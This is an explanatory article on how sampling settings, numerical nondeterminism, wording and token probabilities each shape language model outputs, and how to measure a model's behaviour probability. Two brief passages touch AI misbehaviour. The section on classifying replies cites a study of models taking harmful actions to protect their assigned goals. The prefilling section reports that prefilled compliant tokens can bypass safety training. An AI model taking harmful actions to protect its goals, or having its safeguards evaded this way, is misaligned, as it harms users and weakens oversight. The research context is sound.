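# Separating sampling randomness from policy-level structure in language model outputs

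## How a model's output is drawn from its probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A much simpler program, the sampler, then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Both affect the answers users read, so people who study model behaviour often need to know how much each contributed.

If someone asks a model the same yes/no question ten times, in exactly the same words, and gets yes seven times, the model may give yes a probability of 0.7. But a model with a probability of 0.5 would produce seven or more yeses in 17% of such trials, and one with a probability of 0.9 would produce seven or fewer in 7% of them, so ten answers give only a rough estimate of the probability. Even if the probability is exactly 0.7, it may apply only to that phrasing, and could drop to 0.2 if a few words changed.

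This matters because many studies infer what a model wants or values from outputs like these. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a single output token as a revealed preference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits utilities, numerical scores for how much each outcome is worth, to a model's answers in many pairwise choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and defines preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks", which seven yeses in ten are not enough to establish. Chance can also account for a substantial share of the variation in outputs. On the creative tasks in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), variation within a model's repeated outputs made up about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the quantity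 of output. Anyone who takes one sample per prompt can easily mistake some of that variation for an effect of the prompt.

### From text to token probabilities

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score for each entry, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one:

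pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The name is a loan from physics: in the Boltzmann distribution, to which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) relates the formula, temperature controls how random a system is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

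| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token. In the limit of zero temperature, the sampler always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding.

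The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, divided by the temperature T. If yes and no are single tokens and the only possible outputs, a probability of 0.7 for yes at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. With the same gap, yes has a probability of 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2, and greedy decoding always outputs yes. The network's weights are the same in all four cases. How often a model answers yes is therefore defined only once the sampling settings are fixed, so "policy" will mean the mapping from a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs, with both the weights and the settings held fixed.

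Many samplers also cut off the least probable tokens before drawing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the method now known as top-p or nucleus sampling after finding that plain sampling made text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, drift into gibberish. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together are drawn too often. Top-p ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set from the top whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 in the customer-service example at temperature 1, the sampler keeps three tokens, whose probabilities rise to 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. The probability of denying the request falls from 1.9% to zero, so resampling at that step would never produce a denial. An action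 may therefore be missing from a thousand samples because of this cut, even though the network gave it a nonzero probability.

Outside analysts often cannot change these settings. Moonshot AI fixes top-p at 0.95 for its model Kimi K2.6 and does not let users change the temperature, according to its *Model Parameter Reference*. Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that allows only the default temperature of 1. Analysts of such models therefore study the policy that results from the provider's chosen settings.

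All of this produces one token. The sampler appends it to the text, the network computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An early draw affects all the text that follows it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about a model's favourite colour. The model answers blue, "the color of the sea". If purple replaces blue and the sampler otherwise behaves as before, the text goes on to mention lavender. The remark about the sea came after the draw of blue and depends on it, although it reads like a reason for picking blue.

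### Where the randomness comes from

To pick a token at random, the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. A generator supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the sampler outputs the token whose segment contains u. If "yes" has the segment from 0 to 0.7 and "no" has the rest, the ten numbers 0.12, 0.81, 0.44, 0.67, 0.93, 0.05, 0.38, 0.72, 0.29 and 0.56 give seven yeses and three noes. If the boundary were at 0.9, the same numbers would give nine yeses and one no.

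There are other recipes with the same result. The Gumbel-max trick adds a separate random number to each logit and takes the token with the largest total, and in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) its attraction is precisely that it keeps sampling apart from the model's internal representations. Whatever the recipe, one can write the output as a function:

y = F(x, θ, λ, u)

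Here x is the prompt, θ the weights, λ the sampling settings and u the whole list of random numbers that the answer uses up. Only u is random. Hold it fixed along with the rest and, on controlled hardware, the same output comes back every time. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script for checking this, which loads GPT-2 twice and starts both random-number generators from the same seed, so that the two copies sample identical text. (Commercial servers are messier, and some variation survives on them even at temperature zero.)

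The numbers are pseudo-random because a deterministic algorithm computes them from the seed, but that algorithm does not take the prompt as an input. Chatzi and colleagues define sampling accordingly, treating the prompt and the noise as independent variables that both come from outside the model.

Because of this independence, the long-run share of yeses for a fixed prompt equals the length of the yes stretch. If one group of prompts keeps getting yes and another keeps getting no, the stretches must differ, because the random numbers come from the same distribution in both groups. A small sample can show a pattern by chance. At a yes probability of 0.7, the share of yeses has a standard deviation of about 0.14 over ten draws and about 0.014 over a thousand. Chance patterns fade as the sample grows, and any remaining pattern in which prompts get which answers must come from the probabilities.

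Requests for random numbers make a good test case because one might expect the sampler to determine the answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model received 200 requests for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 and returned 42 in 78% of them. A fair draw would have produced 42 about twice. Coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common answer became 37, returned in 52% of calls. A sampler drawing faithfully from a distribution this lopsided could produce these results, so they don't suggest that the sampler is faulty.

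Watermarks, hidden statistical marks that let a detector recognise machine-made text, can make u depend on the text. This happens in schemes that derive the random numbers from the preceding tokens. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a text watermark on output from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A provider's watermark need not use such a scheme, but with a watermarked model it is worth checking that u is independent before relying on it.

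### From strings to behaviours

A yes in the tally need not be the string "Yes". It could be "Certainly" or "I think so", or three paragraphs that come down in favour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of just twenty tokens, and a great many of them amount to the same answer. Analysts therefore group the strings that count as the same choice or action and add up their probabilities. The total, for one prompt, is the behaviour probability:

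q(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every string y that counts as the behaviour

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this quantity the action likelihood in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Since nobody can list all the strings, they estimate it by sampling answers and sorting them.

Grouping strings by behaviour can change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives "No." a probability of 0.30, "Yes." 0.25, "Certainly." 0.20, "I think so." 0.15 and "It is." 0.10. The last four all mean yes, so the behaviour probability of yes is 0.70. But "No." is the most probable string, and if the five strings begin with five different tokens, greedy decoding will output it every time.

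Anyone measuring a model's answers must also decide how to classify replies such as "It depends". Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, sort each response into harmful action, refusal or neither, because a low rate of harmful action can come from refusals or from responses that never reach a decision. The seven yeses in ten answers are ambiguous in the same way. If the other three answers were all evasions, the behaviour probability of yes may still be about 0.7, even though every answer that took a side was a yes.

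### Noise, wording and tendency

With behaviour probabilities one can take a single answer apart. Let Y be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is anything else. Let q(x) be the probability of yes under the exact wording x, and let q̄ be the average of q over a set of wordings that ask the same thing. Then, as a matter of simple arithmetic:

Y = q̄ + [q(x) − q̄] + [Y − q(x)]

The term Y − q(x) is decoding noise, the variation that comes only from the sampler's draws when the prompt and policy are fixed. It averages out to zero over many repeats. The term q(x) − q̄ is structure tied to one wording, measured by how far that phrasing moves the probability from the average. The average, q̄, describes a stable tendency only if q(x) stays close to it across phrasings. A model that gives yes a probability of 0.7 under every phrasing has such a tendency. A model that gives yes a probability of 1.0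 under seven phrasings and 0 under three others also averages 0.7, but its probability is not close to 0.7 under any of them.

The average also depends on which phrasings it includes and how they are weighted. There is no natural list of the ways people might ask a question, so Scherrer and colleagues let the analyst choose the distribution of phrasings and warn that different choices can lead to different inferences.

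A model's sensitivity to wording is easily mistaken for sampling noise because both make its answers look inconsistent. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models asked to toss a coin gave heads and tails almost evenly in one language but collapsed onto one side in another. When asked for a random integer between −10 and 10, Kimi K2.5 spread its answers nearly evenly in English but returned the same number every time in Chinese. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so the translation must have changed the probabilities.

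Such structure is not necessarily a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a model whose choice flips when the option labels change from a/b to x/y "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form". That seems right about the preference, but the response to surface form is still a regular feature of the policy and would recur if the output were sampled again with different random numbers.

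*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sampling stability, which is steadiness across repeats of one prompt, from perturbation stability, which is steadiness across changes that should not matter, such as a rewording. The distinction comes from psychometrics, where a person can get the same score twice on one test but a different score on another version of it. The seven yeses are evidence only about sampling stability. Another thousand answers to the same question would give an estimate of q(x) to within about three percentage points but leave q̄ as uncertain as before.

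## Why temperature zero does not isolate the policy

Setting the temperature to zero, also called greedy decoding, makes the sampler always take the most probable token. This removes the sampler's random draws, but it also discards most of the information about the probabilities, and outputs on real servers often vary anyway. It is appealing because it takes far less compute than collecting a thousand answers per prompt. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a single greedy run as one of the two common ways to evaluate a language model, alongside repeated random sampling.

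### How temperature changes the odds

In the earlier two-token choice between yes and no, the odds of yes are:

p / (1 − p) = exp((z_yes − z_no) / T)

At temperature 1 the odds are exp(z_yes − z_no). Raising that number to the power 1/T gives the right-hand side for any other temperature, so:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

A probability of 0.70, for example, means odds of 2.33 to 1. Temperature 2 reduces these odds to their square root, 1.53, and temperature 0.5 raises them to their square, 5.44. As the temperature approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit, so odds above 1 go to infinity and odds below 1 go to zero.

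| Probability of yes at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.401 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.599 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.604 | 0.845 | 0.9998 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1 |

At temperature zero, a model that splits 51/49 between two answers gives the same output every time as one that splits 99/1. Models that split 51/49 and 49/51 give opposite outputs, even though their policies are nearly the same at temperature 1. At any temperature above zero, an analyst could in principle recover the temperature-1 probabilities, since 0.845 at temperature 0.5 can only have come from 0.70. This is impossible at temperature zero because every probability above one half has become 1.

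### Behaviours that span many tokens

The odds law applies to a choice between two tokens, but a behaviour is usually a collection of strings. In the earlier example, "No." has a probability of 0.30 and four ways of saying yes have 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If the first token determines which of the five strings is produced, temperature 0.5 squares all five probabilities and rescales them. The total for yes then falls from 0.70 to 0.60, whereas applying the odds law to yes and no as two options would predict a rise to 0.845. At temperature zero the total is 0. This happens because lower temperatures favour the single most likely token, and the probability of yes is divided among four.

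Longer answers break the law even when each behaviour is a single string. At every step the sampler raises the token probabilities to the power 1/T and divides by their new total, Z, so that they sum to one again. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes out the resulting probability of a whole answer:

P_T(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

The odds law generally doesn't extend to whole answers. It would if the product of the Zs were the same for every answer, but that product generally varies because each Z depends on the text so far.

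Karan and Du (2025) write in *Reasoning with Sampling* that low temperature does not sharpen the distribution over whole answers, contrary to a common belief. Their example has three possible two-token answers, ab, ba and bb, whose probabilities are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28 once rescaled to sum to one. The most probable answer is ab, but b is the more probable first token, at 0.56. At temperature 0.5 the probability of ab falls to 0.39, while squaring the probabilities of whole answers would have raised it to 0.56. Greedy decoding starts with b, so it never produces ab. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) notes that methods that adjust one token at a time generally do not produce the most probable sequence.

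Experiments on long answers show how far real behaviour can depart from the law. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four open models solved problems in coding, mathematics and theory of mind, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. In one, the success rate starts at 1 and declines as the temperature rises. In the other it starts at zero, climbs to a peak at some positive temperature, then falls back towards zero as the outputs become more random. (The lowest temperature sampled was 0.075. The starting values are an inference: a deterministic model either solves a question or doesn't.)

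The two-option law would produce no such peak, because the probability of an option that loses at temperature zero would rise steadily towards one half as the temperature rose. Orly and colleagues also found many easy questions whose peak lay just above temperature zero. The model gave the same wrong answer to these questions every time at temperature zero, so a single greedy run would count them as failures, although the model solves them at a high rate when sampled at a slightly higher temperature.

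### Lowering the temperature to reduce variance

One reason to lower the temperature is to get smaller error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this, using the example of a benchmark of true/false questions that a model answers in one token. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, so the scores vary partly because the questions differ and partly because each answer is sampled at random. Asking each question several times reduces only the variance from sampling.

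If the probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. Sampling one answer per question adds another 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the sampling variance but triples the variance between questions to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is therefore unchanged, and repeated sampling can no longer reduce it. With 1,000 questions, repeated sampling at temperature 1 could bring the standard error down to about 0.9 percentage points, but at temperature zero it stays at 1.6.

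In Miller's other example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, with a mean of 2/3. Three quarters of them lie above one half, so the greedy score is 3/4. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance with one answer per question falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the greedy score is eight percentage points too high as an estimate of the model's performance at temperature 1.

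The same arithmetic applies to paraphrases of a single question. Suppose ten wordings have yes probabilities between 0.46 and 0.54, five above one half and five below. Repeated sampling would show that the model is nearly evenly split on every wording. A greedy run would produce five yeses and five noes, and an analyst might well conclude that the wording determines the answer. Temperature zero removes the noise term Y − q(x), but it can greatly inflate the wording term q(x) − q̄.

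These objections to greedy decoding don't apply when users will get greedy outputs. Miller's exception for studies of the model at the new temperature is fair, since a policy includes its sampling settings. If a company runs a document classifier at temperature zero, its greedy answers are what matter, and whether the underlying split was 51/49 or 99/1 may be of little interest until an update changes which answer is more likely. But a greedy answer is not a cleaner measurement of the policy at temperature 1.

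### Why outputs still vary at temperature zero

Even the greedy policy can be hard to observe, because the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A network computes its logits from a very large number of such sums, commonly in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

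Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of operations between runs to parallel threads on the chip, whose scheduling can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes this. It notes that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) gives results identical to the last bit, and that the computation from text to logits normally includes no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. The post instead attributes the variation to batching. Servers process many users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Given the full set of requests, the server is deterministic, but users can't see one another's requests, so the results look random to them.

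To test this, the lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. It got 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the batching explanation, at least on that set-up. The new routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds by default and 42 with the improved version of the routines. SGLang, an open-source system for serving models, has since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible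 RL Training* (2025).

The effect of batch size can be erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. In a batch of eight copies, the output diverged at token 58 from the output of running the prompt alone. In batches of 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128, the two matched. A test of one prompt can't show how often such divergence happens.

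The earlier formula for an output therefore needs another argument:

y = F(x, θ, λ, u, e)

Temperature zero makes the random numbers u irrelevant, but the output can still vary with the numerical environment e, which consists of the batch, the chips and the number format. This variation isn't strictly decoding noise, because e slightly changes the probabilities themselves before the sampler acts. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) therefore calls the cause numerical, not stochastic.

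### Near ties

Small rounding differences change a greedy output only where the top two tokens are close in probability. Yuan and colleagues report a case where one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the runs output different words, each continues from its own text, and the outputs can become very different.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly, with 50 runs per configuration on four models and four kinds of chip. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because of how the softmax converts logits to probabilities. With two options at temperature 1, a small shift in the logit gap changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times the shift, a multiplier of 0.25 when p is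 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Greedy decoding magnifies these shifts. A yes probability of 0.51 corresponds to a logit gap of 0.04 between yes and no. If rounding moves the gap by 0.05 toward no, the probability falls to 0.4975 and the greedy answer flips from yes to no. An analyst using sampled answers would need more than ten thousand under each condition to detect the same change.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on benchmarks under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, greedy answers to over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark diverged at some point across the 12 set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the model's greedy accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across set-ups. When the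 researchers instead sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.7 and averaged the scores, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points. The greedy score was less stable even though greedy decoding is meant to remove noise, but sampling 16 answers takes much more compute than generating one. The researchers recommend repeated sampling for anyone with enough compute, and 32-bit arithmetic for anyone relying on a single greedy run.

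Other seemingly harmless choices have similar effects. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware. Across six models and three benchmarks, changing the format changed the greedy outputs for between 49% and 100% of prompts. No batch size is obviously safe either, since Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones.

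### How much variation remains in practice

The best-known survey of the problem is by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, who ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some tasks the best and worst runs differed by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, are now old, but the study is useful because it separates changes of text from changes of answer:

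| GPT-4o, ten runs at temperature zero | Same text every time | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% of questions | 99.6% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Much of the variation was therefore in phrasing, which an analyst can ignore by grouping strings by behaviour. Grouping doesn't help on college mathematics, where half the questions got more than one answer. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, as one would expect if each extra token is another chance of a near tie. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual serving optimisations, its outputs were deterministic.

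Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose describing this leftover randomness with one number, the temperature at which an ideal, noise-free system would show as much variation as the real one shows at a nominal zero. To estimate it for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, they asked the model 200 questions, 100 times each, and recorded the share of answers to each question that were identical to the most common one. They then ran a small local model, SmolLM3-3B, at a range of known temperatures and found the closest match at 0.05. With a different reference model, Llama-3.2-3B, the closest match was at 0.10, so they report the average, 0.075. Using 30 questions per model, they estimated 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and zero for claude-sonnet-4.

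By the odds law, a temperature of 0.075 would turn a 51/49 split into about 63/37 and leave a 70/30 split all but certain. Rounding behaves roughly the same way, mattering at near ties and hardly anywhere else. But the comparison is limited because, as Fu and colleagues point out, changing the temperature never alters which token ranks first, while numerical noise can. The twofold gap between the reference models makes the second decimal place doubtful. The answers also stopped at 32 tokens. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 completions were still identical at that point, so this method would have assigned that server a background temperature of zero.

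Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, counted distinct outputs as a share of all runs, with 20 or 30 runs per prompt. At temperature zero the share was 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves remotely, and 0.09 for a local copy of llama3.1-8b. A model that produced the same text every time would score 0.03 to 0.05, because that text still counts as one distinct output. The local share is low but still puzzling, because the model ran with a batch size of one and Atil and colleagues got deterministic results on similar equipment. When Nicholson reworded the prompts slightly, the shares rose to 0.57 and 0.27, but that increase comes from the change of wording and shouldn't count as drift in the same sense.

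### Changes to the model and its servers

The system behind a model's name can also change over weeks or months. A new version has new weights, and so a new policy. Faults in the serving system can change behaviour even when the name and weights stay the same. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs at Anthropic. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another, a compiler fault in the step that finds the highest-scoring tokens, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the incident as resolved on September 17. In a later case, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, so the model was continuing from a different text than its users supposed.

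Temperature zero does not protect against any of this. If a researcher sends one wording of a prompt in the first week of such a fault and another after the repair, the fault will look like an effect of the wording. Alternating the two wordings, and recording the date and model version with each answer, makes that mistake much less likely.

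## Reading tendencies directly from token probabilities

Instead of collecting answers, an analyst can read the probabilities that the network computes before sampling. When the whole answer is a single token, these give the behaviour probability q(x) for that prompt directly. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and has no other way of saying yes, q(x) is 0.7. This figure contains no decoding noise, although small rounding differences between runs still affect it. Estimating it by counting answers would take about 2,100 samples to reach a standard error of one percentage point.

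Reading token probabilities directly also measures events too rare to turn up in samples. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it, an open model from Google, gives its most likely opening token a probability of 99.5% on average, about three million times that of the twentieth-ranked token. Sampling would produce the twentieth-ranked token roughly once in three million answers.

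### Adding up tokens with the same meaning

Most software reports the natural logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability or logprob. Taking the exponential recovers the probability. Suppose a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the model's probabilities for the first token are:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.734 | 0.48 | yes |
| No | −1.561 | 0.21 | no |
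| yes | −1.897 | 0.15 | yes |
| Sure | −2.996 | 0.05 | yes |
| no | −3.219 | 0.04 | no |
| All others | | 0.07 | unknown |

The sampler can draw only one token for this position, so the probabilities of tokens that express the same answer add. Yes gets 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.68 and no gets 0.25. An analyst who looked up only the capitalised "Yes" would report 0.48 and might call the model undecided.

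The remaining 7% belongs to tokens such as "Well" and "It", which could lead to either answer, so the probability that the model eventually answers yes lies between 0.68 and 0.75. Analysts often divide by the total probability of the tokens they can classify, which here gives 0.68 / 0.93 = 0.73, the probability of yes given that the model answers straight away. The difference between these two probabilities is small here because only 7% is unclassified, but it could be large if 90% were.

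If these values are for temperature 1, they can be used to calculate the probabilities at other temperatures without further queries. For temperature 0.5, squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives yes a probability of about 0.84.

### Answers with many phrasings

Most answers are longer than one token. An analyst can compute the exact probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but the same meaning can be expressed by many strings. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003, even if the model almost always gives an answer with that meaning. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the total probability of each meaning by sampling.

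The first token's probability is already the sum of the probabilities of every string that begins with it. If the first token always settles the answer, the addition in the table above covers all phrasings at once. There is some support for this assumption. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of recall failures in language models, reports that Yeom and colleagues (2026) traced a model's commitment to an answer to the first decoding step.

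The general formula shows what the shortcut assumes:

q(x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × P(yes | x, t)

Here t runs over all possible first tokens, and the second factor is the probability that an answer beginning with t means yes. The shortcut sets that factor to 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and usually ignores the other tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.06, "No" 0.02 and "I" 0.92, and that a quarter of the answers beginning with "I" agree while the rest decline to answer. Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives an estimated yes rate of 75%. The actual rate is 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.25, or 29%.

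### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's first-token choice disagrees with its written answer. They gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice questions on public issues from American opinion surveys, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. The first-token choice was the option letter with the highest probability. For the written choice, they generated an answer with greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to label it as one of the options or a refusal. Both choices come from the same policy and neither involves a random draw, so decoding noise can't explain a disagreement.

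The first-token choice and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals account for much of this difference. The smallest model refused 51.4% of the questions, and a written refusal has no option letter to compare with the first-token choice. The prompt format also mattered. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a plain instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

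A model's first-token choices and written choices can produce similar overall scores even when they disagree on individual questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, one Mistral model's two sets of choices differed on 15.1% of questions, yet its accuracy was 51.2% by one method and 52.0% by the other. For the smallest Llama 2 model, the first token understated accuracy, at 34.9% compared with 41.0% for the written choices.

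Wang and colleagues also found that in five of the six models, written answers varied less with the order of the options than first-token answers did. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that declines a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), again found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first token matched its text, where the two methods were about equally robust.

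These models are several generations old, and inconsistencies were already less common in the larger ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But tests on newer models suggest that the underlying problem remains. In the first-token exploration study, researchers made models begin with each of their 20 most probable opening tokens and checked whether the finished answers were correct. Gemma4-31B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B assigned their top token probabilities of 99.5% and 97.4%, yet their success rates hardly changed when they began with the others. A base checkpoint's success rate fell from 70.0% with the most probable token to 55.3% with the twentieth. Overall success rates could hide changes on individual problems, but a near-certain first token in a current chat model may reflect only a habitual way of opening a reply.

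Different answers can also begin with the same token. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of a model's final answer during its reasoning, using the answer's first token as a proxy. If the final answer is 49 and the model splits numbers into digits, that token is 4, which also begins 41 and 430. For a Gemma 4 model on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the rate of such collisions was 56.67%. One final answer was written as "21+56-7=70", so it began with the same token as an earlier guess of 21. In such cases, the token's probability overstates the model's commitment to the final answer.

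One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the opening for the model, such as "The answer is", and reading the probabilities for the next token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* mentions a 2025 study by Cappelletti and colleagues that used prefilling in multiple-choice tests. This method measures the probability of yes after that opening, which is only one term of the sum over openings and can be far from q(x). The same paper cites Qi and colleagues (2025) as finding that prefilling a few tokens of a compliant response is enough to bypass a model's safety training. Measuring refusals with such a prefill could therefore give a rate near zero for a model that nearly always refuses.

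### Stated and measured probabilities

Asking a model how likely it is to say something gives it a new prompt, and the reply comes from the model's probabilities for that prompt, not the original one.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how well direct probability measurements agree with those obtained by prompting. The direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompting method quotes the same words, adds a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities after the question. If prompting recovered the model's predictions perfectly, the probabilities would be identical in both cases. Hu and Levy read probabilities both times, so any difference comes from the prompt and not from sampling.

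Four experiments compared reading token probabilities directly with asking the model a question. They covered six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to pick the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), and to judge grammar, first one sentence at a time and then in pairs. Direct measurement nearly always did as well as questioning or better. The two methods' results correlated less as the task moved away from next-word prediction and as the question put more text between the sentence and the answer.

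Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when questioned does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. They suggest that the probabilities of plain sentences might correspond to what linguists call competence, and the answers to questions to performance. They also discuss Katzir (2023), who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. The dispute makes little difference for estimating a behaviour probability, because both prompts give real information about the policy but only one is the prompt under study.

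They used models that are now old, and they tested judgements about language rather than numerical reports such as "I would choose A 70% of the time". The 2026 result on random numbers described earlier supports the same conclusion for later models, which can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. A model's description of how it would answer is therefore weak evidence of how often it would give that answer.

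### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer token, the sampler has already made hundreds or thousands of draws, and the probability at that token depends on all of them. If r stands for one complete reasoning text, the behaviour probability is:

P(yes | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r)

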